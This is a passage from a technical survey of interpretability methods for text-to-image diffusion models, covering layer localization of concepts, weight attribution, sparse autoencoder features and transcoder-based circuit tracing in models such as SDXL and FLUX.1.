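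Their replacement, LocoGen, leaves the prompt undamaged and gives a few cross-attention layers a different one. Ordinarily all these layers receive the same encoded text, so the change is easy to make:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting".
2. Give the second prompt to $m$ neighbouring cross-attention layers and the first prompt to all the others.
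3. Generate the images and measure how well they still match the first prompt.
4. Repeat for every group of $m$ neighbours and keep the group that lowers the match most. (For facts, such as who is president, keep the group that best produces the new fact.)
5. Use the smallest $m$ that gives a large enough change.

LocoGen searches only groups of adjacent layers, which makes the search feasible. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which form 68 groups of three adjacent layers but 54,740 possible sets of three. However, this restriction means LocoGen cannot find a concept that depends on two distant layers.

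The table shows where the selected groups begin. They contain between two and five layers.

| Model | Objects | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 15 | 45 | 45 |

Five people compared 132 pairs of images, with and without the swap, and confirmed the expected change in 92.58% of cases. DeepFloyd was again the exception, because the location depended on the prompt. The group of layers that produced the British monarch started at layer 6, while the group for the US president started at layer 12, so DeepFloyd had no general location for facts.

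OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney images, produced concepts in the same layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that a concept's location depends more on architecture than on training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney may have inherited these locations.

### Locating concepts in diffusion transformers

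LocoGen does not suit models with joint attention, because their middle blocks do not normally read the encoder's output directly. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*. They ran the second prompt through the whole model, recorded the text keys and values in each attention layer, then copied them into the same layer during a run with the first prompt.

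They used this to find the layers that control the words written in an image, as with the prompt "A sign that says 'summer'". They found one such layer among 24 attention layers in Stable Diffusion 3, one among 22 in DeepFloyd and three among 70 in SDXL. In Stable Diffusion 3, the swap was better at removing the old word than at writing the new one. The letter match with the old word fell from 0.54 to 0.27, while the match with the new word rose only from 0.23 to 0.33.

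Testing every layer takes many runs. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, instead rank the blocks with a score that they can compute during ordinary generation. For text token $j$ and image position $i$, the score in one block is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\|_2 .$$

Here $\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that turns the head's result into an update to the image. Unlike an attention map, the score accounts for the value vectors and for cancellation between heads. If two heads add $(0.6,\,0)$ and $(-0.5,\,0.1)$, the total is $(0.1,\,0.1)$ and the score is only 0.14, although both heads attend strongly to the word.

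Zarei and colleagues average the score over image positions, prompts and seeds, and select the $K$ blocks with the highest averages. They then give those blocks a neutral prompt, for example "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert", and check whether Batman disappears. In FLUX, this requires a second run to supply the neutral text vectors for each block.

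The tests covered artistic styles, celebrities, sensitive content, copyrighted characters, landmarks and animals. The three models differed a good deal:

- SANA, which has 10 blocks, concentrated most concepts in a narrow group of them.
- PixArt-α has 28 blocks and reads a fixed T5 encoding through cross-attention. Its concepts were more spread out, but a swap in four blocks removed the style of about 80% of artists. Picasso took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about twelve.
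- FLUX has 57 blocks, and a swap in just two of them noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Animals were harder to remove.

The paper's overview of locations defines each concept's location broadly, as the top 40% of blocks, which is about 23 blocks in FLUX.

The ranking is also only an approximation. In PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues compared their six top-ranked blocks with the best six neighbouring blocks found by exhaustive search. The top-ranked blocks lowered a style-similarity score of 0.848 by 0.070, while the blocks found by the search lowered it by 0.081. The ranking achieved about 86% of the effect with one twenty-eighth of the work, which is a good trade-off, but the comparison doesn't establish how much six random blocks would have lowered the score.

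Better evidence for a particular location comes from two studies that reached the same block of FLUX.1 by different methods. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. They copied one layer's image values from one run into the other during the early denoising steps, and measured how close the result came to the second image. Layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 stood out. Image positions also drew most strongly on the gender or race word at layer 18, the last double-stream block, counting from zero. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which examines attributes such as hair curliness and facial expression, reports that removing everything block 18 adds to the image removes the concept, but that removing its contribution at a single image patch has no visible effect.

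### Details that no word requested

Swapping words in a prompt cannot locate the source of a detail that the prompt leaves unspecified, because there is no word to swap. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated many images from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label the gender, age and race of the person in each one. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict these labels from each layer's activity.

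In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes were generally more accurate after self-attention layers, where image positions read from one another, than after cross-attention layers. This suggests that the model uses the developing image to settle details that the prompt leaves open. A probe shows only that a layer contains the information, so Zaleska and colleagues also shifted the activity of two to four self-attention layers in the direction the probe had learned. This reduced a measure of gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087. With an even split as the target, that is like going from 90:10 to 56:44.

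The text and the picture can also influence each other. Chen and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3 prompts that named only an occupation. Early in generation, the text vectors moved closer to those from a prompt that named the stereotyped gender or race than to those from a prompt that named the opposite one. The researchers attribute this to feedback from the image, although the text encoder may already have contributed some of the bias.

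### Weights that help or suppress a concept

A layer contains millions of weights, and they need not all work in the same direction. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate what would happen if each weight were zero. Testing them one at a time would be hopeless, so their method, CAD, uses a first-order approximation. If $J$ measures how strongly the model produces a concept, then removing a small set $S$ of weights lowers it by about

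$$\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.5 has a score of 0.2, so removing it should weaken the concept. A weight of −0.3 with a gradient of 0.6 has a score of −0.18, so removing it should strengthen the concept. Scoring every weight takes one forward and one backward pass. When Nguyen and colleagues removed 1,000 random sets of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the predicted changes in $J$ were close to the actual ones.

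To erase a concept, they define $J$ as the squared difference between the noise predictions with and without the concept's name, much like Kong and colleagues' measure of the information in a word. Then, in the feed-forward layers, which process each image position separately, they set the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores to zero. To amplify a concept, they base $J$ on how well the model denoises five real photographs of it, and remove the weights with the most negative scores.

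The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the requested object, in per cent.

| Object | Original model | After erasing | After amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| Chain saw | 69.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| Church | 76.2 | 1.6 | 93.8 |
| Gas pump | 79.0 | 0.2 | 94.6 |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4 | 0.2 | 93.4 |

Across the ten objects tested, erasing the target lowered recognition of it from 78.2% to 1.8%, and recognition of the other nine objects from 78.2% to 71.2%. The weights therefore mattered much more to the target, but they also affected the other objects.

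The amplification results show that the object appears more clearly without certain weights, but suppressing the concept may not be those weights' function. The classifier that judged the results already recognised the five original photographs, so part of the gain could come from images that look more typical to that classifier.

### DreamReader

Most of these methods come with code for one or two models. Prakash and colleagues built the DreamReader toolkit to run such interventions through a common interface, with each experiment defined in a configuration file. It can rank components by their effect on the image, steer a model by pushing its activity in a learned direction, translate activity from one model into another, and train sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into a few features.

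The two case studies are small. In one, a steering direction from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also worked in the original model after a small network translated it. In the other, Prakash and colleagues trained an edit on about 1,000 prompts to add glasses to people and characters in SDXL-Turbo. The edit worked in the first part of the U-Net for Simba, but it worked best in the last part for Jack Sparrow. The best place to add a concept may therefore depend on the prompt, as the location of facts did in DeepFloyd.

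Both models are U-Nets, and support for FLUX-style models is still planned. The common interface makes comparisons across architectures easier to set up, but the case studies don't yet include one.

### What a successful intervention proves

The 2023 study by Basu and colleagues found that restoring a cross-attention layer usually did little. LocoGen then removed styles by changing the text input to only a few such layers. Both results can be right, because restoration tests whether a layer is sufficient, while replacement tests whether the layer's usual text input is necessary. Suppose the style appears only if layers A and B both receive "Van Gogh". Restoring A in a damaged run does nothing, because B still doesn't receive the name, but giving A a different prompt removes the style. If either layer is enough by itself, restoring A brings the style back, and changing its prompt has no effect.

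Removing part of a model also tests whether the model can do without it, but can cause general damage. When Nguyen and colleagues removed high-scoring weights from the U-Net's residual modules instead of its feed-forward layers, recognition of the target object fell to 19.0%. Recognition of the other objects fell to 20.9%, so the result is almost no evidence of where the target was. Giving a layer a neutral prompt is less disruptive because the layer still receives ordinary text.

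Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation of a location. After finding the decisive text-encoder layer, Basu and colleagues edited its output matrix $W$ by minimising

$$\sum_i\|Wk_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\|W-W'\|^2.$$

Here $k_i$ is the layer's internal vector for a subject such as "Van Gogh", $v_i$ is the output for its replacement, "a painting", and $W'$ is the original matrix. The second term keeps the change small. The edit takes less than a second. It removed styles and objects when applied to the first self-attention layer but failed in the other eleven, which is good evidence that the first layer is special for this kind of edit.

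A failed edit is harder to interpret. In the 2024 study, Basu and colleagues made similar edits to the key and value matrices that LocoGen had selected. These worked in Stable Diffusion and SDXL but not in DeepFloyd, although the prompt swap had worked in the same DeepFloyd layers. This is probably because the edit changes only the subject's last token, while DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, also puts relevant information in other tokens.

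Different edits can also produce similar results. Nguyen and colleagues erased objects by removing the weights that support them, which reduced recognition of the target to 1.6% and left recognition of other objects at 70.4%. Doubling the weights that suppress the target gave 3.5% and 70.6%. Someone who saw only the second experiment might conclude that the object was stored in the weights that suppress it.

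Research on language models gives stronger reasons for caution. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the likely location of truthfulness. A simple edit worked far better on these heads than on random ones, but when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, the random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. For edits to facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that causal tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked, beyond what the choice of layer explained.

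An edit may also hide a concept without removing it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that make the model unlikely to generate it under any circumstances. After Nguyen and colleagues erased churches from a model, one attack that searches for unusual prompts still produced them in 48% of attempts. In *Finding DoRI* (2025), Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues similarly recovered memorised training images after other methods had removed the weights supposedly responsible. They also found that those methods selected different weights for the same image.

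In their most practical test, Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to remove an artist's style. This worked about as well as fine-tuning all 28 and did less damage to other styles. The test shows that five blocks are enough, but not that the style depends on those five in particular. Showing that would require fine-tuning five other blocks just as carefully and failing to remove the style.

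## Sparse features inside the image generator

A researcher can know which few blocks control a concept without knowing what the activity inside them represents. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by representing each property as a direction across many neurons.

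Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three properties: fur as $(1,0)$, metal as $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and sky as $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. The first neuron has the value −1 when either metal or sky is present at strength 2, so its value alone doesn't show which is present. The values of both neurons together do, since metal gives $(-1,\,1.74)$ and sky gives $(-1,\,-1.74)$. This works only if few properties are present in the same place at once.

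### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without labels. It rewrites a layer's activity $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version used by Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, the equations are

$$s=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b))\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,s+b.$$

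The encoder gives every feature a coefficient, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the example above, with $k=1$, $b=0$ and an encoder that takes the dot product with each direction, the activity $(-1,\,1.74)$ has coefficients of about −1 for fur, 2 for metal and −1 for sky. TopK keeps only the metal coefficient, and multiplying the metal direction by 2 restores the original activity.

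Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\,\|e-\hat e\|^2,\qquad e=h-\hat h.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, $\hat e$ is an estimate of the remaining error built from features that have long been inactive, so that these "dead" features can become useful. Tinaz and colleagues set $\alpha=1/32$ and used 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers, with only 10 or 20 features active at a time.

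### One feature, from image patches to an intervention

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on four of the 11 transformer blocks in SDXL-Turbo's U-Net, using 1.5 million captions. Each autoencoder uses the same dictionary at every position of its block's 16×16 grid, so every feature has a map of where it is active.

Their example picture shows "a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ party". One of its most active features is number 3119 in a block on the U-Net's downward path. Its map highlights chains of lights in the background. The other images that activate it most contain party decorations of several kinds, so "party decorations" is a better label than "chains of lights". To test its effect, Surkov and colleagues changed the block's output $\Delta D$ at every position $(i,j)$:

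$$\Delta D'_{ij}=\Delta D_{ij}+\beta\,S_{ij}\,f.$$

Here $f$ is the feature's direction, $S_{ij}$ is its activation at that position and $\beta$ sets the strength. Some of the lights disappeared at $\beta=-6$, and the decorations became more prominent at $\beta=6$.

Thousands of features are too many to inspect this way, so GPT-4o labeled the features in this block. For each feature, it received five images in which the feature was inactive, four with increasing levels of activation, and the five with the highest activation. In the last nine images, the regions where the feature was inactive were faded out.

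The features were easier to interpret than neurons. Surkov and colleagues took ten images that strongly activated each feature and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to one another. In the block that contains feature 3119, the average similarity was 0.76 for features, 0.65 for neurons and 0.57 for random images. In the U-Net's middle block, features had almost no advantage (0.70 against 0.67).

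A feature does not always respond when a prompt matches its label. Surkov and colleagues generated images from the 100 captions closest to each feature's label, and the feature was active somewhere in the image for 60% of them, compared with 6% for random prompts. Some of the misses may have come from wrong labels or from SDXL-Turbo ignoring the caption.

They then tested control on pairs of images generated from the same noise, such as a pig and a bunny. They transferred from one run to the other the features that differed most between them. In eight of nine kinds of edit, this brought the image closer to the new prompt than transferring neurons did, for the same amount of change to the image. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Copying the raw activity without a dictionary also worked very well, so features are useful more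 for showing what each part of an edit does than for making edits stronger.

Features from one late block were best for editing objects and local details, and features from the next were best for editing colour, material, background and style. Switching on features by hand in the block with the party decorations strongly affected composition, but that block was seldom selected in the benchmark.

### Sparse features in FLUX.1

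In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) moved to FLUX.1 [schnell] and found that standard training left more than 99% of the features dead, although the autoencoder still explained over 60% of the variance in the activity. Most of that variance lies in a few dozen directions, and the surviving features were concentrated in them. The researchers therefore rotated the activity onto its principal components and rescaled each component to the same variance, which reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%.

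Gemini 2.0 Flash rated interpretability by describing what the images that most strongly activated a feature had in common, then judging whether further images fitted the description. Features generally scored higher than neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. A dictionary of activity vectors copied from the training data scored about as well as the autoencoder, but by eye its entries mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features stood for objects such as hats and faces. The scores did not reflect this difference, which matters for prompt tracing because prompts name many objects.

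Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. A feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a feature could remove only small details.

### Composition first, then style, then texture

Tinaz and colleagues studied how features develop over 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, training separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of the process. To label the features without a language model, they used image-recognition software to outline the objects in pictures generated from 40,000 prompts. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature's active region overlapped the object's outline by more than 50%.

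With these labels, they could predict roughly where objects would appear from the first denoising step, when the model's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. The overlap between predicted and actual regions was about 26% for the U-Net's middle block. It rose until about halfway through denoising and then levelled off.

They also intervened at each stage. For layout, they tried to move ten kinds of object into a chosen quarter of the image by strengthening the object's features there and suppressing them elsewhere. For style, they used 1,000 prompts and added a feature for a cartoon look, for sea and sand, or for paintings to the whole image. They counted a style edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's label rose at all. The last column gives LPIPS, which measures how visibly the edited image differs from the unedited one.

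| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average rise in style similarity | Change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Late layout edits put the object in the right quarter of the image about as often as random guessing would (25%), and middle ones did little better. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Late style edits changed only fine texture, and their 78% success rate reflects how easy the criterion is to meet.

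The layout comparison is slightly uneven. The early edits used a strength of 4,000, compared with 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, and the late stage covered half as much of the denoising process as either of the others. The style result is better supported, because Tinaz and colleagues saw the same pattern over a range of strengths. The order also agrees with Yi and colleagues' finding that the prompt fixes an object's overall shape within the first few steps. Tinaz and colleagues expect the same order in other architectures, but they tested only this model.

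### Following features across denoising steps

The same layer processes almost pure noise at the first step and an almost finished picture at the last, so its activity changes a good deal in between. Separate dictionaries for each step fit the activity well, but a feature in one dictionary has no fixed counterpart in the next. A single dictionary for all steps avoids this problem. Surkov and colleagues trained such a dictionary on one-step generation, and it still worked over the 20 steps of the original SDXL, where the set of active features settled quickly. But a single dictionary doesn't directly show when a piece of content entered the picture.

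Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, give a shared dictionary information about the step. Before encoding, they adjust the activity with a scale and a shift that depend on the timestep:

$$x_{\mathrm{mod}}=x\,(1+\mathrm{scale}_t)+\mathrm{shift}_t.$$

The starting values come from the model's own layers for adapting to the timestep. Training also penalises differences between the features of neighbouring timesteps, so some of the stability that TIDE reports across timesteps results from this penalty.

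In PixArt-α, TIDE found features for "near", "far" and "shadow", and for details such as an eagle's beak. It performed modestly better than an ordinary autoencoder. On new data, the mean squared error fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activity rose from 0.962 to 0.964. Training on a random sixteenth of the image positions raised the similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962, without the timestep adjustment.

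Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, take a different approach and train one dictionary on the whole sequence of activity at an image position. They sampled six of the 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A simple linear prediction from the previous sampled step already explained 67% of the variance in the later ones, so an ordinary autoencoder would spend much of its dictionary on content that merely carries over. Yeung and colleagues therefore subtract the prediction and keep the remainder:

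$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i),\qquad z=[a_0,r_1,\dots,r_5].$$

The autoencoder is trained on $z$. Suppose some content appears at the third sampled step and then halves at each later step, giving activity of 0, 0, 4, 2, 1, 0.5. If the linear prediction is half the previous value, the remainders are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, so one feature tied to the third step accounts for the whole sequence.

In the trained model, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between sampled steps, compared with 4% when Yeung and colleagues trained on the raw sequences. But the model reconstructed the raw activity less accurately, explaining 47% of its variance instead of 58%.

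To test whether the timing was right, the researchers switched the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then used the five features that changed most to estimate when the switch happened. The estimate was correct in 60% of 1,160 cases, while estimates from the dictionary trained on raw sequences were no better than the 25% expected by chance.

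A second test used a diffusion transformer that generates images of ImageNet categories, with the category switched at one of three points during generation. A classifier given five features identified the switch point 62% of the time with the new method and 54% with a TIDE-style dictionary. Part of the signal came from earlier switches causing larger changes, and the two methods performed equally well once the researchers removed this difference in size. The five features did not indicate the kind of edit, even when they indicated its timing.

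### Finding a feature with a text query

These studies find a suitable feature by labelling the dictionary or by comparing two generated images. In *D-Scope* (September 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues instead search the dictionary with a text query. They trained 150 autoencoders on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three ways of enforcing sparsity and five ways of preparing the input. The three sparsity methods were TopK, a penalty on the sum of the coefficients (L1), and a method that learns a threshold for each feature and penalises the number of features above it (JumpReLU). Each dictionary has 18,432 features.

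To turn a dress red, the method works as follows:

1. For each feature, find the 64 generated images, out of 10,000, in which it is most active, and cut out the patch around its strongest point. Leave out features that are active in fewer than 64 images.
2. Encode the patches with SigLIP 2, an image–text network similar to CLIP, and average the results, giving more weight to stronger activations. This gives a vector $v_i$ for feature $i$.
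3. Encode the text "red dress" and choose the feature whose vector is most similar. This is direct retrieval. Contrastive retrieval first subtracts the vector for "dress", so that the search concentrates on the colour:
$$i^*=\arg\max_i\; v_i\cdot\frac{t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})}{\|t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})\|}.$$
4. Generate the image again with the same prompt and noise. At every step, add the chosen feature's direction to the activity inside the outline of the dress, at strength $\rho$ relative to the usual size of the activity.

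The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made up of 100 changes to colour, material, pattern, appearance or state, each in ten contexts. The prompt leaves the attribute open in half of the contexts and specifies a different one, such as a green dress, in the other half. The score is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and the edited region. For comparison, a reference method also generates the target image and uses the difference in activity between the two versions of the region.

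The table gives the average rise, multiplied by 1,000. SANA is the slower original of SANA-Sprint and reuses its dictionaries.

| Generator | Direct retrieval, mean of 15 dictionaries | Contrastive retrieval, mean of 15 | Contrastive retrieval, best dictionary | Reference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 |

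With a single feature, the best dictionaries reached 86%, 78% and 86% of the reference method's gain. That is impressive for a method that never sees the target image, but the conditions were favourable. For every case, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and kept the highest-scoring one. The reference method had the same advantage, so the percentages are fairer than the raw gains. The researchers also used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, select the strength and score the result, which favours edits that SigLIP 2 in particular scores highly. The benchmark results include no randomly chosen feature for comparison, and keeping the best of ten attempts could raise the score slightly even with an irrelevant feature.

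Xu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that does have such a control. They used single features to suppress ten artistic styles, such as mosaic and watercolour. A classifier then failed to recognise the style in 54% of SANA-Sprint's images and 44% of Nitro's. When they used another style's feature as the control, the figures were 3.5% and 1.2%. But the effect varied greatly between styles. In SANA-Sprint, suppression worked well for mosaic and hardly at all for neon lines, and in Nitro it was the other way round.

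Feature edits also changed the rest of the picture less than rewriting the prompt did. In SANA-Sprint, regenerating from the edited prompt with the same noise changed the area outside the target region by 0.393 on LPIPS, compared with 0.166 for feature edits with the best dictionary. Because prompt edits also change other parts of the picture, deleting a word at a fixed seed is hard to interpret.

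### Gaps in the dictionaries

A dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activity almost perfectly and still have few usable features. In an early layer of Nitro, one of Xu and colleagues' autoencoders explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features had been active in the last 256,000 training vectors. Across the 30 dictionaries in the steering tests, 41% of the features were active in enough images to be searchable. The smallest dictionary had 373 searchable features, so most concepts a user might request probably had no feature of their own.

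Starting the autoencoder's bias at the average activity increased the number of searchable features in one L1 dictionary from 3,661 to 15,754. But more features did not always mean better control. In Nitro, an L1 dictionary with 1,583 searchable features achieved a gain of 22.6, while a TopK dictionary with 18,189 achieved 18.5. Changes of state or shape, such as opening an umbrella, were harder to produce than changes of colour or pattern.

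A feature can also have a clear meaning without giving control over the image. Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features of a late block in the sloth picture. Most had a clear meaning, but three did not have the expected effect when strengthened or weakened. In the middle block, most interventions had very subtle effects. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only at particular corners or edges, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that the autoencoder uses these to reduce its error when it cannot find $k$ meaningful features.

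The dictionary is not the only possible list of the model's concepts either. Xu and colleagues cite evidence from language models that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features when their random starting values differ. A missing feature for "window" is therefore weak evidence that the generator lacks that concept.

Choosing a concept beforehand is one way to make sure it is present. A concept bottleneck makes a model pass information through a list of named concepts, and a supervised sparse autoencoder ties some of its features to labelled concepts. Surkov and colleagues point out that concept bottlenecks need labelled data, unlike their own method. A predefined list would also miss content that nobody thought to include, which often describes unrequested details.

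### From features back to words

Sparse features identify content in the image, including content the user never requested, but they do not by themselves show which word produced it. Surkov and colleagues connect feature 3119, which affects the lights in the image, to the word "party" because the meanings match. The lights might also have come from "BBQ" or "cinematic", or from an association learned in training. Intervening on the feature does not show which source is responsible, because it changes the lights directly while the prompt stays the same.

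Features are more informative when combined with prompt edits. A researcher could delete "party", generate again from the same seeds, and compare the average activation of feature 3119. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the word would account for most of the feature's activity. The same test would work for a detail the prompt doesn't mention, such as a window, which questions drawn from the prompt would not cover, provided the dictionary has a feature for windows. The prompt-switching test by Yeung and colleagues is similar, but it measures when a change entered the picture, not which word caused it.

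Such a comparison would still not show how the word activates the feature. The dictionaries described here cover only activity at image positions, so they contain no features for the text tokens. Methods that trace this connection use transcoders, which are sparse networks that approximate the output one sublayer computes from its input.

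## Circuit tracing from prompt tokens to image features

Circuit tracing follows a word's effect through a model by breaking that effect into a graph of smaller ones, each from one feature to a later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to study how a language model produces its next word. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as input but produces text. *DifFRACT* adapts it to image generators, mainly FLUX.1 [schnell]. An image has no single output comparable to the next word, so DifFRACT's graphs end at a chosen feature, such as one for red regions.

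### How transcoders get past the feed-forward sublayer

Besides attention, each transformer block has a feed-forward sublayer. Its neurons are nonlinear, so a neuron's response to one feature depends on what other features are active. A feature from a sparse autoencoder usually involves many neurons, which makes its effect on a later feature hard to generalize across inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. This result doesn't establish whether the first feature would activate the second on another input, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

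A transcoder takes the place of the whole sublayer. For an input $x$, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad TC(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

This looks like a sparse autoencoder, but the training target is the sublayer's output instead of $x$ itself. In *DifFRACT*, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-TC(x)\|^2}{\text{variance of }\mathrm{MLP}(x)}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\|z\|_1,$$

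where $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ is the original sublayer's output and the second term keeps most features inactive.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. If nothing but transcoders lies between feature $i$ and a later feature $j$ at the same position, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

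$$z_i\,\big(f_{\mathrm{dec},i}\cdot f_{\mathrm{enc},j}\big).$$

Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The product in brackets comes from the trained weights and is the same for every input.

FLUX.1's double-stream blocks keep the vectors for image patches in an image stream and those for text tokens in a text stream. *DifFRACT* trains one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 of the 19 double-stream blocks, 32 in all. Each transcoder has 49,152 features for vectors of 3,072 numbers, and the average number of features active at a position ranges from 23 to 605. As in TIDE, a scale and a shift adapt the input to the current denoising step. In tests on two blocks, removing this adjustment made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, removing it roughly doubled the error in one block and, in the other, raised the number of active features needed for the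 same accuracy by a factor of 3.5 to 5.3.

The transcoders matched or slightly outperformed sparse autoencoders of the same design, but they only approximate the sublayers. When all 32 replaced the original sublayers, the images kept their composition but lost accuracy in fine details. The final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with those of the original model. Tracing therefore has to account for the transcoders' errors.

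### Freezing attention and normalisation

Attention and normalisation are also nonlinear. To deal with this, the *DifFRACT* researchers run the original model once for a given prompt, seed and denoising step, and store its internal values. They then build a "local replacement model" with three changes:

1. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its spread. The divisor stays at its stored value.
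2. The attention weights stay at their stored values. Each position still receives a weighted sum of value vectors, but the weights can no longer change.
3. A transcoder replaces each feed-forward sublayer, and a stored correction supplies whatever the transcoder missed.

For this one run, the replacement gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding. But in the replacement, as long as the same features stay active, the steps between them use only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so each source's contribution to a later feature is a separate term in a sum.

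The contributions add up in the replacement model because freezing fixes each word's attention weight. The drawback is that the model no longer captures how words compete for attention, so masking "dog" would leave the weight of "green" unchanged.

### Contributions to one feature

Let $h$ be the target feature's preactivation, the value that its ReLU receives at one position. An earlier feature $s$ with activation $z_s$ adds the vector $z_s f_{\mathrm{dec},s}$ to the output of its sublayer. The block multiplies that output by a set of gate values and adds the result to the vector that the next block receives. If $g$ is the gradient of $h$ with respect to that vector, the contribution is

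$$A_{s\to h}=z_s\,\big(g\odot \mathrm{gate}\big)^{T} f_{\mathrm{dec},s},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

One backward pass from $h$ through the frozen model gives $g$ at every position in every earlier block, which is enough to compute the contributions of all earlier features. The pass treats the feed-forward outputs as constants, so each contribution is a direct effect. An effect that goes through another feature appears as two edges. The gradient also passes through the stored attention weights, so a text feature can contribute to an image feature. Those weights depend on the prompt, so each graph applies only to the prompt it came from, unlike the bracketed product in the formula from Dunefsky and colleagues.

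The same calculation works for transcoder errors and for the model's inputs, which are the encoded prompt and the noisy latent. Before the researchers discard anything,

$$h=b+\sum_s A_{s\to h},$$

where $b$ collects biases and other constants.

Here is an invented graph for a red feature at one image patch, for the prompt "a white stop sign", with vectors of only two numbers. The gate is $(0.5,\,1)$. The gradient is $(2,\,-1)$ at the position of "sign" and $(1,\,-0.5)$ at "white", which the patch attends to less.

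| Source | Vector it adds | Gradient times gate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for typically red objects, at "sign" | 5 × (0.8, −0.6) | (1, −1) | 7.0 |
| Feature for white, at "white" | 6 × (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, −0.5) | −4.2 |
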